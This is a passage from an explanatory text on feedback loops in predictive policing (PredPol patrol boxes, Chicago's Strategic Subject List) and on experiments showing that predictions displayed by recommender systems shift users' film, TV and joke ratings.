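PredPol, by then called Geolitica, arranged to close at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product. SoundThinking, which had bought HunchLab in 2018, said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code, so the Los Angeles results aren't evidence that its patrol product works.

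## A change of crime categories that revealed the effect of patrols

The Los Angeles trial was too small to show whether patrols remove more records than they add. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) estimated this net effect separately for several types of record, using a change that a later PredPol customer made to the software's settings.

### Two lists of boxes

The customer was a US jurisdiction of over a million people, which Jabri promised not to name. For each shift, the software listed 24 boxes in every police district for officers to patrol between calls.

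Until 20 November 2019, the day-shift list drew on aggravated assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, thefts from vehicles and calls about gunshots. On that day, the department added burglaries of homes and businesses. The official in charge of the software told Jabri that the change came about randomly. Officers had little reason to notice it, because their maps were still titled "All Crimes".

The software kept computing the old list in the background, although officers no longer received it. This showed which boxes they would have patrolled without the change. Before 20 November, every box on the old list was a patrol target, but afterwards only those also on the new list were. If patrols prevent crime, crime in the old-list boxes should have risen after the change relative to other boxes in the same district.

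The regression covers 8,224 boxes over 286 day shifts, from May 2019 until the start of the Covid pandemic. In simplified form, it is

$$Y_{it} = \beta\,\text{OldDelivered}_{it} + \delta\,\text{Old}_{it} + \xi\,\text{New}_{it} + \text{controls}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the number of recorded crimes in box $i$ during shift $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random variation. The coefficient $\delta$ is the usual difference between old-list boxes and others, whether or not officers had the list. The coefficient $\xi$ is the corresponding difference for new-list boxes once officers had the new list. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra difference for old-list boxes on days when officers had the old list. The controls account for each box's normal level of crime, its crime over the past seven day shifts and twelve months, and anything that affected the whole district that day.

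### What the comparison has to assume

The design works only if the controls account for anything else that changed in November for the old-list boxes relative to other boxes. Seasonal changes could be a problem, because all the data on delivered old lists come from before 20 November and all the data on undelivered ones come from the winter. The controls remove a seasonal rise that affects a whole district equally. But if Christmas shopping increases thefts from cars mainly on the busy blocks that the software tends to flag, thefts there would rise just as the old list went out of use, and it would look as if patrols had been preventing them. Repeating the comparison across November 2018, when the categories stayed the same, would be a good test for this seasonal effect.

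Another possible bias would instead make patrols look less effective than they were. Boxes that dropped off the list when burglary was added probably had few burglaries, so the comparison group may have had less crime to begin with.

Jabri also had no data on where officers went, because the department did not record where its cars were. So $\beta$ measures the effect of putting a box on the officers' list, whether or not anyone visited it. If officers skipped most of their boxes, as the inspector general found in Los Angeles, the effect of a visit would be larger than $\beta$.

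### Fewer serious crimes and more calls about gunshots

The table gives the results per 1,000 box-shifts, where a box-shift is one box for one day shift. Serious crimes are aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft, including thefts from vehicles.

| Type of record | Average in old-list boxes | Effect of giving officers the list | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to −0.01 |
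| Serious crimes, including the eight surrounding boxes | 25.3 | −4.8 | −9.2 to −0.4 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.49 | +0.58 | +0.07 to +1.09 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.06 to +1.6 |

The fall in serious crime is about 31% of the average and is only just statistically significant. With other sets of controls, the estimates ranged from 2.9 to 3.1 fewer crimes. The total for the box and its neighbours fell by more than the total for the box alone, so there is no sign that offenders moved to neighbouring boxes, though they could have moved further away.

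The evidence on traffic incidents is weaker because the interval includes zero. The best estimate is a rise of nearly half the average, well above the 20% that Lum and Isaac assumed for drug crime in Oakland.

These rates come from few events. Jabri's averages fit a jurisdiction with six police districts, which would mean about 41,000 old-list box-shifts with 385 serious crimes, 69 traffic incidents and 20 calls about gunshots. Jabri treats the rise in gunshot calls as a sign that officers were visiting the boxes. An officer nearby may hear shots and call them in, or residents may be more willing to call when they see a patrol car. Both explanations are plausible, but 20 calls are too few to be strong evidence.

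A second method gave a larger fall in serious crime, of 5.0 per 1,000 box-shifts. Jabri trained a neural network to predict from past crime which boxes would be on the list, then compared boxes just above and just below the network's cut-off. The method assumes that the network reproduces the list perfectly, but the network was right 92% of the time, and Jabri left out the boxes it got wrong. The result therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

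### Arrests of Black and white people

Jabri also tested whether the patrols changed arrests of Black and white people by different proportions. The p-value in the table is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the proportional change were the same for both groups.

| Arrests for | Change for white people | Change for Black people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
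| Serious violent crime, in the box | −82% | −8% | 0.085 |
| Serious violent crime, including surrounding boxes | −68% | +24% | 0.019 |
| Serious property crime, in the box | −100% | −70% | 0.64 |
| Traffic incidents, in the box | No clear change | Weak evidence of a rise | 0.047 |

The gap in arrests for violent crime comes from a fall in white arrests, as neither change for Black people is distinguishable from zero. The gap depends on very small numbers. Assuming there were six districts, officers arrested two white people and 24 Black people for serious violent crimes in the boxes while they had the old list. The regression implies that without the list they would have arrested about 11 white people and 26 Black people. A few more white arrests would have removed much of the gap. A common correction for making four comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four meets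 it. So the racial findings are a reason to study more cities but are not firm results by themselves. The Los Angeles trial had detected no change in the ethnic mix of arrests.

*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) used far more data, from 242 US cities between 1981 and 2018. It estimated the effect of hiring more officers, not of where a city sends them. Each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year, and arrests for serious crimes fell. But each one also made 7 to 22 more arrests for low-level offences, mainly liquor violations and drug possession, and the increase in those two was 2.5 to 3 times larger for Black people.

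That agrees with the traffic result in the PredPol boxes but not with the result for violent crime, because in the 242 cities, arrests for serious crimes fell most among Black suspects, relative to population.

### How the type of crime sets the direction of the loop

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the software. Patrols can deter burglaries and robberies, which victims mostly report, so using those crimes damps the loop. Police mostly discover traffic offences themselves, so patrols add to the records, and using these offences can drive a runaway loop.

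Suppose two boxes, A and B, are identical, and each year the software sends a year-long patrol to whichever had more records the year before. Without a patrol, each box has ten burglaries and ten recorded drug offences a year. A patrol prevents three of the burglaries and finds five more drug offences. In the first year, before any patrols, A has 11 records and B has 9 by chance. The table shows what happens if the software uses only burglaries or only drug offences, assuming no chance variation after the first year.

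| Records in A and B | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries | 11 and 9 | 7 and 10 | 10 and 7 | 7 and 10 |
| Drug offences | 11 and 9 | 15 and 10 | 15 and 10 | 15 and 10 |

With burglaries, the patrol goes to A in the second year, to B in the third and back to A in the fourth. Over time, each box gets half the patrols, which is right for two identical boxes. With drug offences, the patrol goes to A every year. The gap between the boxes' records grows from two to five and stays there, although both boxes have the same amount of drug crime.

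If the software adds the two types together, the net effect of a patrol determines whether the patrolled box's total rises or falls. In this example, a patrol removes three records and adds five, so the box gains two records and keeps its patrol.

Jabri's estimates allow the same calculation for a real department. After the change, the software's inputs were serious crimes and gunshot calls. Giving officers the list reduced serious crimes by 2.9 and increased gunshot calls by 0.6 per 1,000 box-shifts. If the software weighted all records equally, the net effect was 2.3 fewer records, so the loop was damping overall. The department didn't feed traffic incidents into the software, so the extra ones could not affect later forecasts. If it had, the net effect would still have been 1.5 fewer records on average, though a box with little serious crime and a busy road could easily have gained records.

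Without deterrence, reported incidents only weaken a runaway loop, as Ensign and colleagues showed. With enough deterrence, they can reverse it.

The loop was probably weak for most boxes, though. A box that stayed on the list for every day shift in a year would have had about one fewer serious crime on record, out of three or four. Of the 1,924 boxes that were on the old list during the study, almost half were on it for fewer than six shifts, far too few for patrols to have much effect on a year of data. Only about 6% were on it for more than 100 shifts.

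### Successful patrols that look like false alarms

A damping loop is less harmful than a runaway loop, but it can badly mislead anyone who evaluates the forecasts. In years two to four of the example with two boxes, the burglary software always picks the box that turns out to have fewer burglaries, so it scores zero out of three, while the drug software scores three out of three. Neither forecast contains any information, because the boxes are identical. The burglary patrols prevent nine crimes, and each prevented crime counts against the forecast that sent the patrol.

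If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the officer may have deterred someone, so The Markup left visited boxes out of its main test in Plainfield. Officers visited 81 boxes with robbery, assault or burglary predictions, and none had a matching crime. The patrols may have prevented nothing, because at the success rates in the unvisited boxes, only about 0.3 crimes would be expected in those 81.

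To separate the two explanations, a department has to withhold some forecasts at random. Police in the German cities of Stuttgart and Karlsruhe and the surrounding area did this in 2017 and 2018 with PRECOBS, a program that issues an alert when it predicts that one burglary will lead to more nearby. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) evaluated the trial. After an officer accepted an alert, a random draw determined whether patrols received it. GPS data from police cars showed that patrols spent 100 to 125% more time than usual in areas for which they received alerts. They also spent more time near other burglaries, but the increase was smaller.

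No further burglary followed 82% of the automatically generated alerts that were passed on, compared with 67% of those that were withheld. An evaluator who saw only the first figure would conclude that the software was wrong more than four times out of five. The withheld alerts suggest that without patrols it would have been wrong about two times out of three, and that the 15-point difference came from burglaries that patrols prevented.

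The difference could be chance, however, and the alerts that officers created themselves showed the opposite pattern, with no further burglary after 73% of those passed on, compared with 84% of those withheld. Gerstner and Dohse found a significant effect only after adjusting for other factors. They estimated that passing on an alert led to 0.29 fewer burglaries, compared with an average of 0.42 burglaries after a withheld alert. This estimate is hard to interpret because one of the factors was police presence, which passing on an alert increases.

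Such trials are rare. A systematic review described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) found 161 studies of place-based forecasting, six of which were randomised real-world tests. The rest tested algorithms on past data.

A department that mistakes prevented crimes for forecasting errors can replace a good program with a worse one. Suppose it tests a rival program on the same days, without sending patrols to the rival's boxes. Patrols reduce crime in the current program's boxes but not in the rival's, so the rival may score higher even if its forecasts are less accurate.

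Retraining can cause a similar mistake, because the software lowers a box's score after successful patrols and sends the officers elsewhere. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) analyses a related problem, in which an inspector detects violations only by looking and the risk changes over time. An inspector who stops looking whenever the data suggest that the risk is low does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data, because the inspector can't see when the risk returns. Police who rely on victims' reports have less of this problem, since they still learn of new burglaries, but only after they happen.

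## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

PredPol and HunchLab rank places, but a few police departments have used similar methods to rank people. The European Union now bans some systems of this kind. The best-known list of people is the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago Police Department used from 2013 to 2019 to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the models with federal grants.

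A list of people can create a feedback loop much as a map of boxes can. Police watch a listed man more closely and arrest him for something they would otherwise have missed, and the arrest raises his score in the next version of the list. Lum and Isaac open *To predict and serve?* with Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list. In late 2013, a police commander came to his home to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police.

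### Scores from shared arrests

The 2013 pilot predicted who would be murdered, not who would kill. It drew on the sociologist Andrew Papachristos's finding that homicide victims cluster in networks of people arrested together. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes a model with just two inputs, first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. A man had a first-degree link if police had arrested him together with a later homicide victim, and a second-degree link if they had arrested him with someone who had in turn been arrested with a later victim.

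The program added up each person's links over five years, giving recent ones more weight. It then fitted a quadratic curve, so each extra link raised the predicted risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the predicted risk was thousands of times the general public's. The researchers thought this was probably an artefact of the curve, and the scores stopped at "500+".

Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to get the names of the 20 highest-scoring people in its area, plus everyone whose score was at the cap. A police operations centre first reviewed the names, using its own intelligence as well as the scores, and made some changes. The final list had 426 people.

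District commanders got the names with hardly any instructions. According to interviews, seven districts sent officers to find listed people, ten told officers to make contact if they noticed them, and five did some of both. Researchers observed 48 presentations at management meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in over two thirds of them. When senior officers did discuss it, their suggestions included finding ways to detain listed people for longer, although the model had identified them as likely victims.

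### What happened to the people on the list

The police weren't willing to choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues at RAND built a comparison group from people not on the list. Some of them scored as high as people on the list, partly because the operations centre had left them off and partly because districts with few high-risk people had filled their 20 places with lower scorers.

The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave each a weight of

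$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that a person with that record would be on the list. Someone with a 50% chance counts as one person, while someone with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. This made the comparison group similar to the listed people in age, race and arrest history, but it held only about as much information as 273 people. The listed people still had higher average scores (269 against 209) and more second-degree links, so the researchers adjusted for both in a regression.

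The table shows the results for the year after listing. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among listed people. The intervals were calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 | 0.58 |
| Murdered | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 | 0.01 |
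| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 | 0.33 |

The data provide no clear evidence that listed people were less likely to be shot or killed. The intervals are wide enough that listing could have cut the odds of being shot by more than half or raised them by three quarters.

The list didn't visibly affect the city's homicide rate either. Homicides fell by about four a month when it was introduced, but the researchers found similar or larger falls when they pretended it had started in any of the six months before. Only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

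The clearest difference was in arrests for shootings, but only nine listed people were arrested for one, compared with five in the matched comparison group. If those five are out of an effective sample of 273, the raw rates are 2.1% and 1.8%, so much of the figure of 2.88 seems to come from the regression's adjustments. The study also tested five outcomes, and a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.01, which this result just misses.

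### Possible reasons for the extra arrests

Saunders and colleagues suggest that officers used the list to find suspects. Police told the researchers that they looked at the people on the list after a shooting. That would explain why arrests for shootings went up while the number of listed people who got shot did not change detectably. If the police arrested the right people, the list helped solve crimes, but the study counts arrests, not convictions.

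More police contact could also have led to more arrests. Listed people had 48% higher odds than the comparison group of having at least one contact card, which officers fill in after an encounter, although officers may have filled in more cards for people they knew were on the list. But contact explains almost none of the difference in shooting arrests. On the scale of the regression, multiplying the list's effect on contact (0.41) by the effect of contact on shooting arrests (0.024) gives 0.01, compared with the list's direct effect on shooting arrests of 1.06.

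The paper gives two interpretations of this result. Its discussion section presents it as support for the suspect-list explanation, since detectives can pick a name from a list without having met the person. Its results section instead states that listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, regardless of their contact with police. This second interpretation is plausible because the operations centre chose names partly on intelligence that the researchers couldn't see. If the centre kept the men whom officers already suspected of violence and dropped the others, listed people would have had more arrests even if police had never used the list afterwards.

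Another possibility is that the programme backfired and led listed people to commit more shootings. The researchers tried to check this using the dates of the shootings, because the list can't have caused a shooting that came before it. They had dates for only five of the nine arrests, and four of those five shootings came after the list, compared with 60 of 68 in the unweighted comparison group. The researchers doubt that the programme backfired, since nobody they interviewed mentioned a surge in shootings by listed people, but they don't rule it out.

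The explanation that officers used the list to find suspects has the most direct support, because it came from the police. But the paper doesn't trace any of the nine arrests to an officer who had consulted the list.

Later accounts often go further than this. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) says the list was shown to predict arrest rather than involvement in gun violence. The RAND study tested what happened when police used the model's predictions, not whether they were accurate. In its raw figures, 0.7% of listed people became homicide victims within a year, compared with about 0.4% of the unlisted people with links, though the listed group had just three deaths.

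### Scores for almost 400,000 people

By the time RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the police were using version 5, which worked quite differently. It gave everyone arrested for any offence in the previous four years a score from 0 to 500. The City of Chicago's public release of this data, *Strategic Subject List*, lists eight inputs. Two are the number of times the person had been a victim of a shooting and the number of times they had been a victim of another serious assault. The others are age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and whether the person's criminal activity was rising or falling.

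The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used the published scores to estimate the weight of each input. Age mattered most, with each extra decade lowering the score by about 40 points. Having been shot or assaulted mattered much more than arrests for weapons or drugs, and gang affiliation barely mattered.

These weights suggest that a new arrest didn't always raise a score. If police arrested a man at 20 and again at 23 for shoplifting, his age at latest arrest went up by three years, which would have lowered his score by about 12 points, not counting any change in his trend. An arrest for violence would have added points.

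The police said they would pay closer attention to anyone with a score of 250 or more, according to Upturn (2017), a non-profit that studies technology and justice. Almost 290,000 people scored that high, far too many to watch. In practice, police and social workers visited people with high scores to warn them and offer services. District commanders could also use the score when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution.

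### How a list can look accurate without predicting violence

In May 2016, the police cited arrests as evidence that the list worked. They said it included over 80% of the people arrested for shootings that year and 117 of the 140 people arrested in a recent drug and gang raid, according to *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. "We are targeting the correct individuals," said the police superintendent, Eddie Johnson.

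Upturn replied that being on the list might simply predict being raided by the police. The figures are also less impressive because so many people had scores. Anyone arrested in the past four years could count as being on the list, and people arrested for shootings often have earlier arrests. The New York Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores, whom Johnson held responsible for much of the violence, accounted for less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016.

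Suppose a police department draws 1,000 names at random, calls them a high-risk list, and compares them with 1,000 other people. In each group, 50 people shoot and wound someone during the year, and 40 others are shot. Detectives normally make an arrest in 10% of these shootings, but they check the list first, which raises the rate to 30% for shootings by people on it.

| Outcome | Listed | Not listed |
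|---|---|---|
| Committed a shooting | 50 | 50 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 15 | 5 |
| Shot | 40 | 40 |
| Arrested for a shooting or shot | 55 | 45 |

If the department counts arrests, its random list seems to triple the chance of finding a shooter. If it then retrains the model, the ten extra arrests raise the scores of the people arrested, and the new list seems to rest on better evidence. If the department counts victims instead, it can see that the list has no predictive value.

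The last row matters because Chicago's later models predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning either a victim or an offender. Combining the two reduces the false advantage but doesn't remove it. The model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the 29% came from arrests.

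### Counting gunshot victims instead of arrests

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) chose to predict who would be shot rather than who would be arrested. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, so who appeared in the arrest data depended heavily on which cases police solved. Most gunshot wounds are reported, because most victims get medical care and Illinois requires healthcare providers to tell the police about firearm injuries.

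Upturn had objected that police don't learn of every shooting, citing a national survey in which victims said they hadn't reported more than half of violent crimes. But that figure covers all violent crime, and gunshot wounds are much harder to hide. Heller and colleagues compared police counts with those of the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group that also uses news reports. For 2019, the police counted 2,639 victims and the archive counted 2,641. The two counts aren't fully independent, because the archive gets some of its information from the police. However, deaths also made up a smaller share of recorded shooting victims in Chicago (14 to 17%) than nationally (22%), which suggests that Chicago's police miss relatively few non-fatal shootings.

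A model trained on Chicago police records predicted who would be shot in the next 18 months, and it was tested on a later period than the one it learned from. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 16.6% were shot, compared with 0.9% of everyone the model scored. On average, the model didn't overestimate the risk for Black people, even though they are overrepresented in the police data. So police records can predict gun violence, at least when the task is to identify likely victims.

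Changing the outcome a model predicts doesn't remove police influence from its inputs. This model still used arrest records. Of the 4,244 people it ranked highest, 486 later became victims, compared with 432 when it ran without each person's own arrest history. It made no prediction for a third of the city's shooting victims because they had too little recent contact with the police.

A programme that works would also reduce the number of people shot, which would make the predictions look worse, as with burglaries in patrolled boxes. The advantage of predicting who gets shot is that police attention has little effect on whether a victim enters the records. A related Chicago programme, READI, used a similar model to offer voluntary help to men at high risk. It didn't share information about them with law enforcement, so detectives couldn't use its predictions to find suspects.

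### Old scores and arrests without convictions

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the scores were unreliable. The police had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records lacked the person's age at latest arrest, even though age strongly affected the score. Others showed criminal activity after the person's death.

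The models also treated every arrest as proof of an offence, even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. People who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest, so an arrest without a conviction could have consequences years later. Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score.

In 2016, the police dismissed RAND's findings as out of date and said version 5 was more than three times as accurate as version 1, according to Fox News' *Chicago police push back on criticism of crime prediction system*. They also said repeated evaluations had shown very accurate results. The Chicago Office of Inspector General later found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

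So the evidence for a feedback loop is strongest for the pilot and mostly indirect after that:

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Listing led to more recorded police contact | Observed in the pilot, but officers may only have recorded more of it |
| Listing led to more arrests for shootings | Estimated from nine arrests, with several possible explanations |
| Arrests raised later scores | Inferred from the inputs of the later models |
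| Higher scores led to more police attention | Police policy, but nobody measured the effect |

Nobody followed people through the whole loop, and for long periods it couldn't have been completed. In a later talk, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood says that the pilot list never changed during the year RAND studied it. New arrests also couldn't change the scores between 2016 and 2019. A loop could have run through the updates before August 2016 or the new model of January 2019, but no study shows that it did. The new model dropped drug arrests, which depend most on where officers look. But it gave similar scores to people with many arrests in common, so one person's arrest could have raised the others' scores.

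The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. They had not yet received the algorithm from the institute that built it. The Inspector General told them to delete the scores from their databases, but officers had also been writing scores into arrest reports since March 2015, and other agencies could read those reports.

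## Experiments in which a shown prediction changed people's ratings

Most of the evidence for feedback in policing is indirect, because researchers can rarely change a forecast and keep everything else the same. They can do this easily with film ratings, by telling one group of viewers that the system expects them to give a film 4.5 stars, telling another group 1.5 stars, and comparing the ratings they give afterwards. If the shown prediction changes their ratings, it also changes the data that a site uses to retrain its model and measure the model's accuracy.

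Pagan and colleagues would class this as an outcome loop, because the prediction changes the result it predicts. It can happen even if the recommender doesn't influence which films people watch.

### Rating films again on MovieLens

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) tested whether predictions influence ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that computer scientists at the University of Minnesota built for their research. In the first experiment, users re-rated films. For some films, the site showed a "prediction" one point above or below the user's earlier rating.

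Users mostly repeated their old rating when they saw no prediction, but their new rating tended to move towards an altered prediction when they saw one. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release on the study.

In a second experiment, users rated films they hadn't rated before. Some saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, while a control group saw the system's real predictions. Ratings again moved towards the predictions shown.

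Users were less satisfied with a system that gave skewed predictions, but their ratings shifted anyway. A site that distorts its predictions may eventually lose its users' trust, but by then it will have collected many distorted ratings.

### Television episodes and jokes

The MovieLens users rated films from memory, and someone who only half remembers a film might reasonably treat the prediction as a reminder. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* by having people rate things they had just seen for the first time. The researchers expected an anchoring effect, in which people start from a number they have seen and don't adjust far enough from it.

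In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before watching, some read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it had predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 in the first group, 2.78 in the second and 3.22 in a control group that saw no prediction. A difference of 3 points in the prediction therefore moved the average rating by 0.70, or 0.23 per point.

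The second experiment used a working recommender, which predicted each person's rating of a show from their ratings of similar shows. It chose a show that the person hadn't seen, with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5. Each of the 197 participants then saw the real prediction, a number 1.5 points above it, a number 1.5 points below it, or no number. On average, people who saw the inflated number rated the show 0.40 above the real prediction, and people who saw the deflated number rated it 0.12 below. Between those two groups, ratings rose by an average of about 0.17 for each point added to the number shown.

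In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes to train the recommender and then 40 more with a prediction beside each. The researchers had altered 30 of those predictions by up to 1.5 points:

| Change to the prediction | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | None | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating minus real prediction | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

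Ratings rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.35 points for each point of distortion, so even a small error in a prediction has a small effect. The correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged widely, from −0.27 to 0.87. Some of that range must be chance, because each person rated so few jokes.

### Whether people have to trust the system

Two more groups in the sitcom experiment saw the same numbers with a warning that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. The gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, and they repeated this conclusion in the journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

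This is plausible, but the 2011 figures don't establish it. One gap was significant and the other was not, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the difference between the gaps is 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.35. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about a fifth of the time. The paper also reports a standardised effect of 0.16 with the warning, but its averages imply about 0.27. A warning label may well weaken the pull, but a site shouldn't rely on one to remove it.

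The main finding is firmer, because ratings were higher after high predictions than after low ones in all three experiments. But the participants were paid volunteers in a laboratory, and some may have followed the prediction because they had little reason to care about their rating. Three of the four researchers worked at the University of Minnesota, where the MovieLens team was based, so outside replications would be useful.

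Psychologists have found anchoring easy to reproduce in classic tasks such as estimating a quantity. Studies of its effect on preferences have had inconsistent results, according to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019), which examined how much people were willing to pay for things.

### A lower measured error from the same prediction

When people shift their ratings towards the prediction they are shown, a recommender looks more accurate than it is. For example, a viewer would give a film 3.0 stars if left alone, but the site predicts 4.0. If ratings move 0.3 stars towards the prediction for each star of difference, the viewer gives the film 3.3. The site then records an error of 0.7 stars, when the real error is 1.0.

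In general, if $\theta$ is the viewer's own opinion, $p$ the prediction shown and $k$ the pull, the recorded rating $y$ and the measured error are

$$y = (1-k)\,\theta + k\,p \qquad\qquad p - y = (1-k)(p - \theta)$$

The pull also puts any new model at a disadvantage. Suppose a new model predicts 2.4 for the same film, and the viewer never sees this number. The new model is closer than the old one to the viewer's real opinion, with an error of 0.6. But measured against the recorded rating of 3.3, its error is 0.9, so the old model appears more accurate.

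On another film the rival might err in the other direction and gain from the pull, so the comparison has to cover many films. Let $P$ be the old model's real average squared error and $Q$ the rival's, and assume that their errors are unrelated. The old model then scores $(1-k)^2P$ and the rival scores $Q + k^2P$, so the rival gets the better score only if

$$Q < (1-2k)\,P$$

With a pull of 0.3, the rival's squared error has to be less than 40% of the old model's, so its typical error has to be at least 37% smaller. A site that tested new models on its logged ratings could reject several real improvements.

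The experiments give a rough check on whether showing a prediction lowers the measured error. For jokes, the typical gap between the real prediction and the rating was 1.07 points when people saw no number and 0.99 when they saw the real prediction, about 8% less. For television shows, it was 0.95 without a number and 0.97 with one. So the error fell much less for jokes than the 30% in the example, and it didn't fall at all for television shows. This is probably because much of the gap is random variation in how people rate, which the pull doesn't remove. That variation adds equally to both models' scores, so it doesn't change which one scores better.

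### Several rounds of retraining

Now suppose that a film has 100 early ratings averaging 4.0, perhaps from fans of the director, while most people would give it 3.0. The site shows everyone the average of all ratings so far. Another 100 people rate the film in each round, with a pull of 0.3:

| Round | Prediction shown | Real error | Measured error | Prediction without any pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
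| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.65 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 3.41 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 3.25 |

The prediction still moves towards 3.0, so this isn't a runaway loop, but the pull slows it down. It takes 31 more batches of ratings to bring the prediction within 0.1 of the truth, instead of the nine it would take without the pull. The MovieLens researchers expected something like this, and warned that a site would take longer than people had assumed to recover from a flood of fake ratings.

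A field experiment on film rentals gives some reason to think such errors fade. *Culling the Herd* reports that researchers changed the number of "likes" beside films on a menu that 22,043 customers used, and found little evidence that this affected sales in the long run.

The result changes if the site adds a new error in every round. Suppose it promotes a film by always showing one point more than the latest average rating. It first shows 4.0, and people give the film 3.3. It then shows 4.3, and they give it 3.39, so the next prediction is 4.39. Each round moves the prediction further from the truth, so this is a runaway loop, but the prediction levels off at 4.43. For a pull of $k$, the final error is $1/(1-k)$ times the error that the site adds each round, or 1.43 times when $k = 0.3$.

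Adomavicius and colleagues did not settle how far a recommender could pull people's ratings by repeatedly showing them biased predictions. This arithmetic suggests it could not pull them very far as long as the pull stays around 0.3, and the pull may weaken if people lose trust in the site. But the calculation covers only one film, and real recommenders also pass errors on to other films and users.

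### Taste, reporting or memory

A shifted rating could mean that the prediction changed how much the viewer liked the film, how they remembered it, or only which number they chose. A site could fix the problem by hiding the prediction while people rate if only the number changes, but if their taste changes, the loop will also affect what they watch next.

Faded memory can't be the whole explanation, because the sitcom viewers rated the episode right after watching it. A prediction can also change ratings without affecting the viewing. In groups that saw the prediction only after the episode, ratings were 0.55 higher when the prediction was high than when it was low, compared with 0.70 in groups that saw it beforehand. The difference between 0.55 and 0.70 could easily be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out some effect on the viewing.

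Later experiments on how sites display predictions also suggest that predictions affect how people report their enjoyment. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays biased ratings less than numbers did, though none removed the bias completely. Bockstedt explains in *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* that the bias was also stronger when people rated on the same scale as the prediction. The scale shouldn't matter much if the prediction simply made people enjoy the film more. However, the researchers found that matching scales caused only part of the bias.

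*Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) reports three experiments with ranked lists of recommendations. Lists without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on how people later rated the items, but the bias returned when predicted ratings were added. This suggests that the older results apply less to a home page that shows only a row of films. The experiments don't cover a chatbot that praises a film in words, which falls somewhere between a bare list and a predicted rating.

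These results don't rule out a lasting change in taste, because participants in the sitcom and joke experiments gave one rating, immediately after the experience. To detect a lasting change, researchers would have to ask the same people for another rating weeks later without showing a prediction, or see what they chose to watch.

### Recovering ratings free of the system's influence

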